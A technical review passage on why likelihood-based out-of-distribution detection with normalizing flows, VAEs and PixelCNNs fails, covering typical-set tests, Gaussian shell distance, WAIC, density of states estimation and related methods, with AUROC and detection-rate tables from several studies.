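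The likelihoods of generated images can differ greatly from those of real ones. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found that images generated by normalizing flows and by diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, almost always had lower likelihoods than both in-distribution and OOD images. This was true even of models trained on MNIST, which had seemed to behave normally because they give OOD images lower likelihoods than MNIST digits.

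Kamkari and colleagues suggest an explanation for flows, based on work by Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues. Flows for images usually reserve some components of the latent vector for fine detail. Natural images of any kind have similar fine detail, such as sharp edges, and the flow maps it to values very close to zero, where the Gaussian density is highest. When the flow generates an image, however, it samples these components from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The generated image therefore has a lower likelihood than a real one, even if it looks similar. This explanation does not cover diffusion models, whose behavior Kamkari and colleagues leave as an open question.

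This finding complicates the claim that OOD images lie outside the typical set. If a model's samples score well below both photographs and house numbers, then both lie outside the model's typical set, so membership cannot distinguish them. House numbers stand out only because they lie farther from the set than photographs do, or because the test takes its center from photographs.

An error in the entropy estimate also affects which novel batches the test can detect. Suppose the estimate is higher than the average negative log-likelihood of normal images. A novel batch whose average lies between the two is then closer to the estimate than a normal batch is, so the test will not flag it. Novel batches whose averages are below that of normal images become easier to detect. This could explain why the test did better on MNIST, which has unusually high likelihoods, when it used the sample-based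 estimate, but missed NotMNIST completely. Nalisnick and colleagues instead attribute the results to the wider spread of the samples' likelihoods, and expect better models to improve the estimate.

Small errors in the center matter too. When Bomatter and colleagues replaced the training average with an average over held-out photographs, the AUROC for single SVHN images rose from 0.790 to 0.803. One would expect a small improvement, because overfitting gives training images slightly higher likelihoods, which moves the center towards SVHN.

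### Larger batches and imperfect models

Larger batches make novel images easier to detect, but they also make the model's own errors easier to detect. A bound by Morningstar and colleagues separates the two effects. Let p be the distribution of real images, q the model's density and s the number of images in a batch. For a typical set centered on the entropy of p, the chance that a batch of real images falls outside satisfies

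P(outside) × ε² ≤ KL[p, q]² + (1/s) Var[log q(x)]

KL[p, q] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which the average negative log-likelihood of real images under the model exceeds their true entropy. The difference between a batch's average negative log-likelihood and the entropy has a mean of KL[p, q] and a variance of Var[log q(x)]/s. The mean squared difference is therefore the right-hand side, and the bound follows from Markov's inequality. A larger batch reduces the variance term but not the KL term.

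The same reasoning applies if the center is the model's entropy instead. The constant term is then the squared difference between the average score of real images and that entropy. A center computed from training images nearly eliminates this term, which is a good practical reason to use them.

An experiment from 2026 shows what can happen when the center comes from the model. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied probabilistic circuits, which are networks that build a joint distribution from simple one-variable distributions by multiplying them and taking weighted averages. With suitable restrictions on their structure, circuits allow exact calculation of likelihoods and many averages, which deep generative models do not. The team trained each circuit on one class of a dataset and treated every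 other class as OOD. The typicality test served as a baseline, with reference samples drawn from the circuit and a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Averaged over five datasets of tabular records, such as census data, it flagged the following shares of batches:

| Batch size | Samples from the circuit | Real data from the training class | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| 10 | 6% | 5% | 35% |
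| 100 | 5% | 9% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 75% | 85% |

The false-alarm rate is correct at every batch size for data sampled from the circuit. For real data it rises to 75%, because a batch of 1,000 is large enough for the test to detect the circuit's slight errors. At that size, the test flags normal batches almost as often as novel ones. For MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 black or white pixels, it flagged 57% of normal batches of 1,000 and 99% of novel ones.

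Bhumika K and colleagues replace the single likelihood with a list of likelihoods from many points inside the circuit, each covering some of the variables. Their test statistic is the distance between the batch's average list and the average expected under the circuit, which they can calculate exactly. On the tabular data, their test flagged 72% of novel batches of ten, compared with 35% for the typicality test. With batches of 1,000, its false-alarm rate on real data was 18%. On single MNIST digits, the typicality test did better, detecting 62% compared with 42%.

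But the new method has the same weakness when the data are harder to model. On full-size (28 by 28 pixel) MNIST images, the method's false-alarm rate was 82% with batches of 1,000. Both tests measure whether data fit the model, so a large enough batch of ordinary images will fail if the model is imperfect.

### A limit that more images cannot remove

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that if the images come from the model, the gap between their average negative log-likelihood and the model's entropy converges to zero as the batch grows. They also prove that if the images come from another distribution q, the gap stays above zero, so the test detects them once the batch is large enough, unless the typical set of q lies inside the model's. In that case the test can fail to detect them however large the batch is.

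The proof shows what blindness amounts to. As the batch grows, the gap converges to

|E_q[−log p_θ(x)] − H[p_θ]|

where the first term is the average negative log-likelihood of the novel images under the model. If it equals the model's entropy, the gap vanishes, whatever the images show.

The test is more likely to miss out-of-distribution batches when the model has high entropy. The logarithm of the typical set's size is at most M(H + ε), so a model of more varied images can have a larger typical set, with more room for another distribution's typical set. In the experiments, the test performed worst on CIFAR-10 batches with the Glow trained on ImageNet, the most varied of the datasets. It flagged 2% of two-image batches, 20% of ten-image batches and 74% of 25-image batches. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of log-likelihoods instead of just the average, flagged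 89% of the 25-image batches.

Bergamin and colleagues use a standard Gaussian to show how a second statistic can help. In this example, the typicality test depends only on the average squared length of the vectors in a batch, so ten copies of a single vector of length √d would pass with a gap of zero, even though they are clearly not independent draws. The score test, an older method, measures how sharply the batch's likelihood changes as the model's parameters move from their current values. Its statistic here is the squared length of the vectors' sum, which is ten times as large for the ten copies as it is on average for ten independent draws. The score test would miss ten vectors near the center because their sum is short, but the typicality test would detect them because their lengths are atypical. Bergamin and colleagues combined the two tests and found the combination more accurate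 overall.

Passing the typicality test means only that a batch did not look unusual in one respect. Nalisnick and colleagues note that safety-critical uses would require the opposite starting assumption, that a batch is OOD until the evidence shows otherwise. Such a test would need additional datasets, whereas theirs uses only the training distribution.

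## Novel images whose likelihoods match the training data

A test that uses only likelihoods can't detect novel images if normal images have the same likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2019 experiments. Under a model of clothes, the likelihoods of letters overlapped almost perfectly with those of clothes. The same happened with photographs of animals and vehicles under a model of faces. For two other pairs of datasets, the overlap was large enough to make the typicality test weak.

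### Letters scored by a model of clothes

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a PixelCNN, a Glow and a VAE on FashionMNIST and tested each on the letters in NotMNIST. The table shows the share of NotMNIST batches that the typicality test flagged.

| Model trained on FashionMNIST | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| VAE | 99% | 100% | 100% |

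Under the PixelCNN, the test also flagged 3% to 5% of batches of held-out clothes, a higher rate than for batches of letters. The two sets of likelihoods match in distribution as well as on average. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, flagged at most 1% of NotMNIST batches, and histograms of the two sets coincide almost exactly.

Under the VAE, however, two letters are nearly always enough. The overlap between letters and clothes therefore depends partly on which model scores them.

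Two further tests showed that the PixelCNN does contain information that separates the two datasets. Both use the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels, which describes how small changes to each pixel would raise or lower an image's likelihood. The maximum mean discrepancy here compares the gradients in a batch with those of training images, and the kernelized Stein discrepancy uses the batch's gradients to compare it directly with the model. The table gives the share of batches that each test flagged under the PixelCNN.

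| Test | Source of the batches | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | NotMNIST | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Kernelized Stein discrepancy | NotMNIST | 8% | 61% | 99% |
| Typicality | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | MNIST | 5% | 27% | 59% |
| Kernelized Stein discrepancy | MNIST | 5% | 29% | 70% |

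The gradient tests can detect the letters that the typicality test misses, but they are much worse at detecting handwritten digits, whose likelihoods are unusually high. They are also unreliable on letters, since under Glow the Stein test flagged no more than 1% of NotMNIST batches at any batch size.

### Photographs scored by a model of faces

For a Glow trained on CelebA, the log-likelihoods of faces, CIFAR-10 images and CIFAR-100 images peak at nearly the same value. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the typicality test's gap was smaller for the CIFAR images than for the test faces, so by this measure the CIFAR images are more typical of the model.

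Larger batches can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to catch the OOD images would also flag the faces.

For single images, the outcome depends on the spread of the likelihoods as well as their average. Morningstar and colleagues trained a Glow model with a similar architecture on CelebA. The one-sided test had an AUROC of 0.404 for CIFAR-10 and 0.427 for CIFAR-100, so the photographs tended to have slightly higher likelihoods than the faces. The two-sided test reached 0.634 and 0.671.

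If the log-likelihoods of faces and photographs followed bell curves of equal width, a one-sided AUROC of 0.404 would imply a two-sided AUROC of 0.52. The measured value is higher, which suggests that the photographs' likelihoods are more spread out. If the averages were equal, a spread about one and a half times as wide would be enough to produce an AUROC of 0.634. So a two-sided test can do somewhat better than chance on single images even when a test of batch averages fails completely.

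Other models separate the same two datasets fairly well. Wang and colleagues also used CelebA as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, with these AUROCs:

| Model trained on CelebA | One-sided test | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| VAE with 64 latent dimensions | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| VAE with 512 latent dimensions | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Multivariate Gaussian fitted to pixels | 0.72 | 0.70 |

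All four models tend to give the photographs lower likelihoods than the faces, as Bishop's rule requires. Even a plain Gaussian does better on this pair than Glow, a far more flexible model.

### Photographs scored by models of other photographs

The photographs in the other two pairs resemble each other more closely. Under a Glow trained on ImageNet, the typicality test missed most CIFAR-10 batches of two or ten images but caught most batches of 25. Its detection rates roughly fit bell curves whose centers are 0.6 standard deviations apart, compared with about 1.7 for SVHN under the CIFAR-10 model. The curves overlap heavily but not completely, so bigger batches still help. CIFAR-10's novelty here is also debatable. ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so the two datasets differ more in how people collected and processed the images than in their subjects.

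CIFAR-100 is harder to detect. When Nalisnick and colleagues used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. Under the bell-curve model, this implies a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations, and the test would need about 330 images per batch to flag half the batches. For single images, Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.548, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

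Nalisnick and colleagues were not surprised that the typicality test failed to distinguish CIFAR-100 from the CIFAR-10 training data, because they mistakenly took CIFAR-10 to be a subset of CIFAR-100. Morningstar and colleagues note that both datasets come from a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, but their class labels do not overlap. Even if CIFAR-10 were a subset, that would not explain the failure. The test can fail indefinitely when the novel data's typical set lies inside the model's, but here the training data would lie inside the novel data.

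Some CIFAR-100 classes do look like CIFAR-10 classes, though, and a detector can hardly be blamed for confusing different kinds of vehicle. Wang and colleagues built a cleaner benchmark by removing vehicles and all animals except insects from CIFAR-100. The remaining images show things such as flowers, furniture and insects, which do not occur as classes in CIFAR-10. Because both datasets come from the same collection, they should differ little in resolution, compression and other traces of how people prepared them. The AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10 were:

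| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | One-sided test | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Multivariate Gaussian fitted to pixels | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| VAE with 64 latent dimensions | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| VAE with 512 latent dimensions | 0.59 | 0.58 |

No version of the likelihood test does much better than guessing, although a person could sort these images easily. The VAEs do contain information that helps tell the images apart. Wang and colleagues also subtracted the VAE's reconstruction from each image and tested for correlations among the pixels of the residual, and this test reached AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80.

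In a second benchmark, Wang and colleagues controlled the backgrounds more tightly by using images from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. The training images were blends of two classes, such as bus and vending machine, and the OOD images were pure examples of either class. Across four models and three pairs of classes, the two-sided test had AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.78. It beat the one-sided test in only two of the twelve comparisons, so checking for unusually high likelihoods usually made detection worse.

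In an even simpler case, Morningstar and colleagues turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, and the two-sided test had an AUROC of 0.501, about chance. Their Glow model gives an upside-down truck about the same likelihood as an upright one. Whether an upside-down truck counts as novel depends on the application, but a detector that uses only this model's likelihoods won't detect it.

### Why any single score has blind spots

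Any detector that reduces an image to one number can fail in this way. Zhang and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that, for any such score φ(x), there are distributions different from the data distribution for which the detector does no better than guessing at any threshold. The result holds even if φ uses the exact density of the data, so it does not depend on errors in a trained model. It requires only that, for some range of scores that occurs with positive probability, images with the same score are not all identical.

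The proof constructs such a distribution:

1. Group all images by their score.
2. Within some of these groups, pick a subset of the images and make them less likely.
3. Make the other images in each group more likely, so that the group's total probability stays the same.

The new distribution differs from the original because some images have become rarer relative to others with the same score. But each group of images with the same score has the same total probability as before, so the distribution of scores is unchanged. Any threshold on the score therefore flags novel images exactly as often as normal ones.

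Coin tosses give an extreme example. If we toss the biased coin sixteen times and then move all the heads to the front, only 17 sequences are possible, one for each number of heads, and they look nothing like ordinary sequences. But moving the heads doesn't change how many there are, and that number determines the likelihood. The rearranged sequences therefore have exactly the same distribution of likelihoods as ordinary ones, so the two groups are equally typical.

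Zhang and colleagues illustrate the proposition by changing samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian in two ways. One change moves the samples onto a diagonal line. The other flips the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, so all the points lie in two opposite quadrants. Each coordinate still follows a standard Gaussian after the flip, but the two now have a correlation of 2/π, or about 0.64. Neither change affects a point's distance from the center, so neither can be detected from the density of the original Gaussian.

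The proposition is about single images, but larger batches do not help a test that uses only the images' scores, because if novel and normal images have the same distribution of scores, so do independent batches of them. The gradient tests can still succeed on NotMNIST because they use more information about each image than its likelihood.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that the typicality test is no better than chance whenever the plain likelihood test is no better than chance, arguing that subtracting a constant from the log-likelihood only shifts and rescales its distribution. However, the typicality test also takes the absolute value, which folds the distribution. The claim is correct if the likelihood test is no better than chance at every threshold, since the two distributions of likelihoods must then be identical, but not if the test merely has an AUROC of 0.5.

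For example, suppose that the log-likelihoods of novel and normal images both follow bell curves with the same mean, but the curve for novel images has twice the standard deviation. The one-sided AUROC is then 0.5, and the two-sided AUROC is about 0.70. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in an additional experiment with a smaller PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. On the reduced version of CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.50 for the one-sided test and 0.57 for the two-sided test.

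Proposition 1 shows that undetectable distributions exist, but not that anyone will encounter them. A distribution made by rearranging coin tosses is artificial. The NotMNIST letters matter because they have the same likelihoods as images of clothes under a PixelCNN, even though nobody designed them to.

### Consequences for the typical set hypothesis

The descriptive claim that OOD images always lie outside the typical set is false. NotMNIST letters have ordinary likelihoods under the PixelCNN, and CIFAR images have ordinary likelihoods under the CelebA Glow. The test takes its center from training images, so the letters are as typical as real clothes but may not be as typical as the model's own samples. The claim about SVHN still holds, since SVHN images as a group have unusually high likelihoods under models trained on CIFAR-10.

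They weaken one argument for that claim. Nalisnick and colleagues took the absence of house numbers from the CIFAR-10 model's samples as a sign that house numbers lie outside its typical set. But a typical image can be extremely unlikely to appear. With 1,600 tosses of the biased coin, any particular typical sequence has a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁹⁸, so a sequence chosen in advance will almost certainly never appear. Similarly, a model could give all letters ordinary likelihoods and never generate one, if letters make up a tiny enough share of the images with those likelihoods. The absence of house numbers shows that they have little probability mass, but not that they are atypical.

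These cases provide less evidence about the causal claim that high-dimensional geometry explains high likelihoods, because they involve no high likelihoods. The disagreement between the models is still relevant to that claim. Letters are typical for the PixelCNN and highly atypical for the VAE, but they cannot be both under the true distribution of clothing images. At least one model must substantially misestimate how likely letters are relative to clothes, even though both learned from the same images. Estimation error can therefore be large enough to determine whether a dataset falls inside a model's typical set, but this does not show that it caused the high likelihoods of SVHN.

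The overlap in likelihoods between novel images and training data most weakens the normative claim that typical-set membership is the right test of novelty. An unusual likelihood may be a reason to suspect that an image is novel, but an ordinary one is no evidence that the image is familiar unless one already knows that novel images would score differently. In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues called such overlaps a "fundamental limitation" of using the likelihoods of deep generative models, and one that seemed worse than the reversal they had reported in 2018.

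### Density of states estimation

Morningstar and colleagues reply that the limitation lies in using only one statistic. A novel image with an ordinary likelihood may be unusual in other ways that the same model can measure. Their method, density of states estimation, takes its name from statistical physics, where the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given value of some quantity, such as energy. It works as follows:

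1. Choose several statistics that the trained model can calculate for any image.
2. Calculate them for all the training images.
3. Estimate how common each value, or each combination of values, is among those images.
4. Flag a new image if its values are rare.

For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the Gaussian log-density of the latent vector and the volume term. A VAE has five, including the quality of the reconstruction and how much the distribution of the image's latent codes differs from the model's prior. One version of the method estimates a smooth density for each statistic and adds the log-densities. The other uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training images in the space of all the statistics.

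This can help because the two terms in Glow's log-likelihood can offset each other. If a novel image has a volume term 500 nats above average and a latent term 500 nats below average, its likelihood is average. On a graph with the two terms as axes, images with equal likelihoods lie on diagonal lines, so the typicality test accepts every image in a diagonal strip, however far along the strip it lies. Morningstar and colleagues plotted CelebA and CIFAR-10 images this way for the Glow model trained on CelebA. The CIFAR-10 images lay mostly in the same strip as the faces, but at a noticeable distance from them.

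The table compares AUROCs for single images under Glow.

| Trained on | OOD images | Two-sided likelihood | Separate densities | One-class support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.671 | 0.867 | 0.956 |
| CelebA | Mirrored faces | 0.526 | 0.945 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
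| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |

For the CelebA model, the extra statistics solve most of the problem. Glow contained the information needed to separate faces from other photographs, but adding the two terms together hid it. The model itself can therefore distinguish the two datasets.

However, the support vector machine ranks a mirrored face as more unusual than an unmirrored one 98.5% of the time, even though a mirrored face looks ordinary. A detector this sensitive to left and right may be separating CIFAR-10 from CelebA by something other than what the images show.

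The extra statistics hardly help with CIFAR-100 or upside-down images under the CIFAR-10 model. Three statistics may be too few, or they may be the wrong ones. The theory offers little guidance on choosing better ones. Morningstar and colleagues tried to rank statistics with their bound on how often real images fall outside the typical set, but the bound's values for several statistics were indistinguishable, so they used all the available statistics. Adding irrelevant statistics did little harm in an experiment with FashionMNIST and MNIST, where 10,000 statistics of pure noise reduced the AUROC by only about 1%.

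Density of states estimation also redefines a "typical" image as one whose values for some chosen statistics are common among the training images. This is a reasonable way to look for novelty, but it no longer depends on entropy or on the geometry of high-dimensional distributions. Zhang and colleagues argue that such methods work because they compensate for errors in the model.

Proposition 1 also applies to this method, because the method reduces each image to a single score. In the coin example, a detector that recorded only the number of heads and the longest run of heads would catch most of the rearranged sequences. But it would miss them if someone instead rearranged the tosses into a different fixed pattern for each number of heads, choosing the patterns so that the longest runs were also ordinary.

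## Distance from the Gaussian shell in a flow's latent space

A normalizing flow seems to allow a typicality test that needs no estimate of the model's entropy. A perfect flow maps in-distribution images x to latent vectors z = f(x) that follow a standard Gaussian, whose typical set is the Gaussian shell. Under the simplest version of the typical set hypothesis, photographs should land in the shell and house numbers outside it, probably nearer the center, where density is highest.

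### Two typical sets for one flow

The change-of-variables formula splits an image's log-likelihood into a latent term, log g(z), and a volume term, v(x) = log |det ∂f/∂x|. The same split applies to typicality. Subtracting the model's entropy from the image's information content gives

−log p(x) − H[p] = ½(|z|² − d) − (v(x) − E[v])

where E[v] is the average volume term over the model's own samples. The left side is the gap that the typicality test measures in image space. The first term on the right is the corresponding gap for the Gaussian, as Nalisnick and colleagues derived in 2019, and it is zero when |z| is exactly √d. The second term is the amount by which the image's volume term exceeds the average.

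If the volume term is the same for every image, the typical sets in latent space and image space coincide. Otherwise they can differ greatly. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, point out that distance in latent space measures typicality only if the flow preserves volume. An image can lie exactly on the shell and still have a log-likelihood 2,000 nats above the typical value, if its volume term is 2,000 nats above average. Images of house numbers are somewhat similar under the standard Glow, with a slightly low latent term and a very high volume term.

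The shell still matters for sampling, because a flow almost never generates an image whose latent vector lies outside it, whatever that image's likelihood.

### Where Glow puts photographs

In the 2019 revision of *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi measured the lengths of the latent vectors that Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 assign to images from three datasets. The Gaussian shell has a radius of 55.4, but the mean lengths for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA ranged from 42 to 54, so even the training distribution fell short of the shell on average. The length of a Gaussian sample has a standard deviation of 0.7, which puts these means between two and nineteen standard deviations below the shell's radius.

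A flow that has found the best overall scale for its latent vectors gives its training images an average squared radius of exactly d, the dimension of the latent space. Multiplying every latent vector by a constant c changes the average latent term of the log-likelihood by −½(c² − 1)E|z|² and the volume term by d log c. The sum of these changes is largest when c²E|z|² = d. Choi, Jang and Alemi suggest that maximum likelihood training forces photographs toward the center of the Gaussian, but the volume term counteracts that pull.

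If the photographs had a radius of 42, enlarging all latent vectors by 32% would have raised the photographs' average log-likelihood by about 200 nats, or 0.09 bits per dimension. Short radii are therefore more likely to come from an imperfectly fitted model than from maximum likelihood itself. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) trained a later Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs plus shifted and mirrored copies, and the radii of normal photographs peaked close to 55.4, the radius of the shell.

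However, latent vectors can have the right average squared radius without being Gaussian. If half the photographs had a radius of 40 and the other half 67.4, the average squared radius would be about 3,072, but no photograph would be in the shell.

### Shell distance and WAIC

Choi, Jang and Alemi used distance from the shell as a detector and compared it with the plain likelihood and with WAIC, a score from an ensemble of models. WAIC stands for Watanabe–Akaike information criterion. They trained five Glows on CIFAR-10 from different starting parameters and calculated

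WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

across the five models. A low score marks an image as OOD. The variance penalizes images on which the models disagree. The table gives the AUROCs from *WAIC, but Why?*

| OOD images | Distance from the shell | Likelihood of one model | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.744 | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | 0.229 | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | 0.123 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
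| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 mirrored | 0.462 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.440 | 0.506 | 0.504 |

Distance from the shell detects house numbers moderately well, but it does far worse than guessing on the other two datasets of real images. An ImageNet picture lay closer to the shell than a CIFAR-10 photograph in 88% of pairs. This can easily happen when the training images lie off the shell, because novel images may then land closer to it by chance.

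WAIC's success puzzled its proponents, who had shown that it should not detect atypicality. In a toy example, they fitted ten Gaussians to overlapping subsets of samples from a standard Gaussian. WAIC was highest at the origin and fell steadily outwards, so the atypical center scored as the most normal point. They expected WAIC to miss SVHN for the same reason, because they took SVHN's high likelihood to mean that its latent vectors lay closer to the origin than those of CIFAR-10. This inference ignores the volume term. When WAIC detected SVHN perfectly, they concluded that it was premature to treat typicality as the sole explanation for the reversal.

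Their explanation was that the latent radii of SVHN and CelebA images varied more from model to model than those of CIFAR-10 images, so the variance penalty lowered the SVHN and CelebA scores. In the 2018 experiment of Nalisnick and colleagues, SVHN's log-likelihood exceeded that of held-out CIFAR-10 images by about 2,290 nats. If five models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of only 48 nats (0.02 bits per dimension) on SVHN would cancel that lead, because the penalty is the variance and 48² is about 2,300. WAIC may therefore depend heavily on how consistently the models train.

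Other teams did not reproduce these results. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models and found that the WAIC scores of house-number images overlapped with those of photographs or exceeded them. They tried the optimizer and early-stopping rule from the original experiment, but neither made a difference. The table shows AUROCs reported later for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Measured by | Model | WAIC on SVHN | WAIC on CelebA |
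|---|---|---|---|
| *WAIC, but Why?* | Glow | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | 0.143 | – |
| Osada and colleagues | Glow | – | 0.504 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Continuous flow | 0.332 | 0.450 |

Bomatter and colleagues looked at the variance separately and found it about the same for photographs and house numbers. They suspect that their continuous flows train more consistently than the original Glows.

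If WAIC's success had been replicated, it would have supported estimation error as the cause of the reversal, since disagreement between models is a sign that at least some of them are wrong. The failed replications remove most of that support. They don't strengthen the case for the shell-distance test, because its poor results on CelebA and ImageNet don't depend on WAIC.

### The annulus method

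Nalisnick and colleagues applied a version of the shell-distance test to batches of images and called it the annulus method. They kept the center at √d but set the threshold from batches of held-out images, as in their typicality test. The table shows the share of batches each test flagged under Glow.

| Trained on | Source of the batches | Test | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
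| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Annulus | 9% | 19% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Typicality | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Annulus | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Typicality | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | Annulus | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | Typicality | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Annulus | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Typicality | 14% | 100% | 100% |
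| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | Annulus | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | Typicality | 8% | 69% | 100% |

The annulus method does worst on the pairs best known for the reversal. It flagged no MNIST batches at any batch size, even though it flagged 1% to 3% of normal batches of clothes. By this measure, handwritten digits are at least as typical of the model as clothes. However, the method is better than the typicality test at detecting ImageNet pictures and NotMNIST letters.

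This surprised Nalisnick and colleagues, because both tests come from the same definition. They suggest that the typicality test benefits from the volume term, which the annulus method does not use. The result fits the 2018 split of Glow's likelihood and counts against the simplest version of the typical set hypothesis, in which images of house numbers lie near the center of the latent Gaussian.

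The two sets of experiments also gave different results for ImageNet. In the Glow models of Choi, Jang and Alemi, ImageNet images usually lay closer to the shell than the training images did, but the annulus method flagged 87% of two-image ImageNet batches. Both experiments used the same basic model design and training data, so an image's distance from the shell must depend strongly on the details of training.

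### What the latent radius leaves out

*Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* (2021) distinguishes goodness-of-fit testing, which checks whether data came from the model, from OOD detection, which checks whether they came from the source of the training data. Even a perfect test of whether latent vectors are Gaussian would do only the first. A flow's samples have Gaussian latent vectors by construction, but real photographs need not. An image off the shell may therefore be OOD, or it may be an ordinary photograph that the flow models badly.

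The radius also contains no information about direction. Osada and colleagues tested the shell-distance detector on their better-fitted Glow, and its AUROC on CelebA was 0.849, compared with 0.229 in the earlier experiment. It reached 0.842 on another set of varied photographs and about 0.90 on pictures of bedrooms, living rooms and towers. But it barely beat chance on photographs altered slightly by the Carlini-Wagner attack to fool a classifier, with AUROCs of 0.511 and 0.542 for two strengths of the attack.

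To find out why, Osada and colleagues split each latent vector into parts with 2,688 and 384 components and measured the length of each part. In the altered photographs, one part was longer than in normal photographs and the other was shorter, so the total length was almost unchanged. Their detector avoids this problem by using the whole vector. It shifts the latent vector by an amount that depends on its distance from the shell, runs the flow backwards and measures how far the result is from the original image. On the same altered photographs, it had AUROCs of 0.950 and 0.952.

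Some of the images that the radius does detect are unexpectedly farther from the origin than the shell. Photographs altered by a stronger attack had a median radius of 63.9 under the CIFAR-10 model, about 12 standard deviations beyond the shell. Faces were also beyond the shell under a model of more varied photographs. The latent density there is lower than in the shell, so these images are unlike points near the center of a Gaussian, which have high density but are atypical.

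### Typicality under several models

An ensemble might compensate for errors in a single model's typical set. Laine and Tomlin propose accepting data only if they fall in the typical set of every model in the ensemble. They tested this on synthetic data with a known density, a mixture of 20 well-separated Gaussians in 100 dimensions. They trained five models of the same form from random starting points.

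Each model could have represented the true distribution exactly, but each used only about 12 of its 20 components and put density in some of the gaps between the true clusters. The margins were chosen so that each typical set would include about 95% of its own distribution's samples. The learned typical sets contained 93% to 96% of the real data, but the true typical set contained only 34% to 43% of each model's samples. A typicality test with one of these models would therefore accept many points that the true distribution almost never produces.

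The ensemble helped because the models made different mistakes. Laine and Tomlin drew 1,000 samples from each model and kept those that were typical of all five. They kept about 40%, and 94.8% of those lay in the true typical set. The paper also reports that 96.6% of real data passed all five tests. This can't be right if the samples and margins were the same, because one of the models accepted only 93.2% by itself.

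Laine and Tomlin prove that the region shared by the models' typical sets overlaps the true typical set if every model is close enough to the true distribution, and that two models' typical sets overlap little if the models differ enough. They present the theorems as motivation, not as a guide to choosing an ensemble, and they did not test the method on images. The method can correct only errors that the models do not share. House numbers had almost the same lead in likelihood under five Glow models, so adding more Glows would probably help little. A mixed ensemble could help with the NotMNIST letters, which are typical for a PixelCNN trained on clothes but not for a VAE.

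### One latent vector as thousands of draws

The components of a standard Gaussian vector are independent, so a single latent vector for a CIFAR-10 image should look like 3,072 separate draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian. In May 2026, Bomatter and colleagues used this property to test images one at a time without using their likelihoods. Their method, Signal in the Noise, runs a continuous flow backwards from image to noise and calculates two statistics.

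The first is the Anderson–Darling statistic, which checks whether the components have the right distribution. With the components sorted from smallest to largest and Φ(z) for the chance that a standard Gaussian value is below z, it is

A = −d − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/d) [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍d+1−i₎))]

A wrong mean, variance or shape makes A large. The second statistic checks for correlations between components. It breaks the vector into waves of different frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean power. The ratio is close to 1 for independent Gaussian noise and higher when the vector contains regular patterns.

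The method combines the two statistics by finding, for each, the share of held-out photographs with a lower value, and uses the larger share as the image's score. Flagging every score above 0.95 would produce too many false alarms, because either statistic can push an image over the threshold, so the method corrects the threshold using a second set of held-out photographs. This controls the false-alarm rate even if the flow is imperfect, although a poor flow will miss more novel images.

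The table compares AUROCs for single images under the same flows.

| Trained on | OOD images | Two-sided likelihood | Density of states estimation | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
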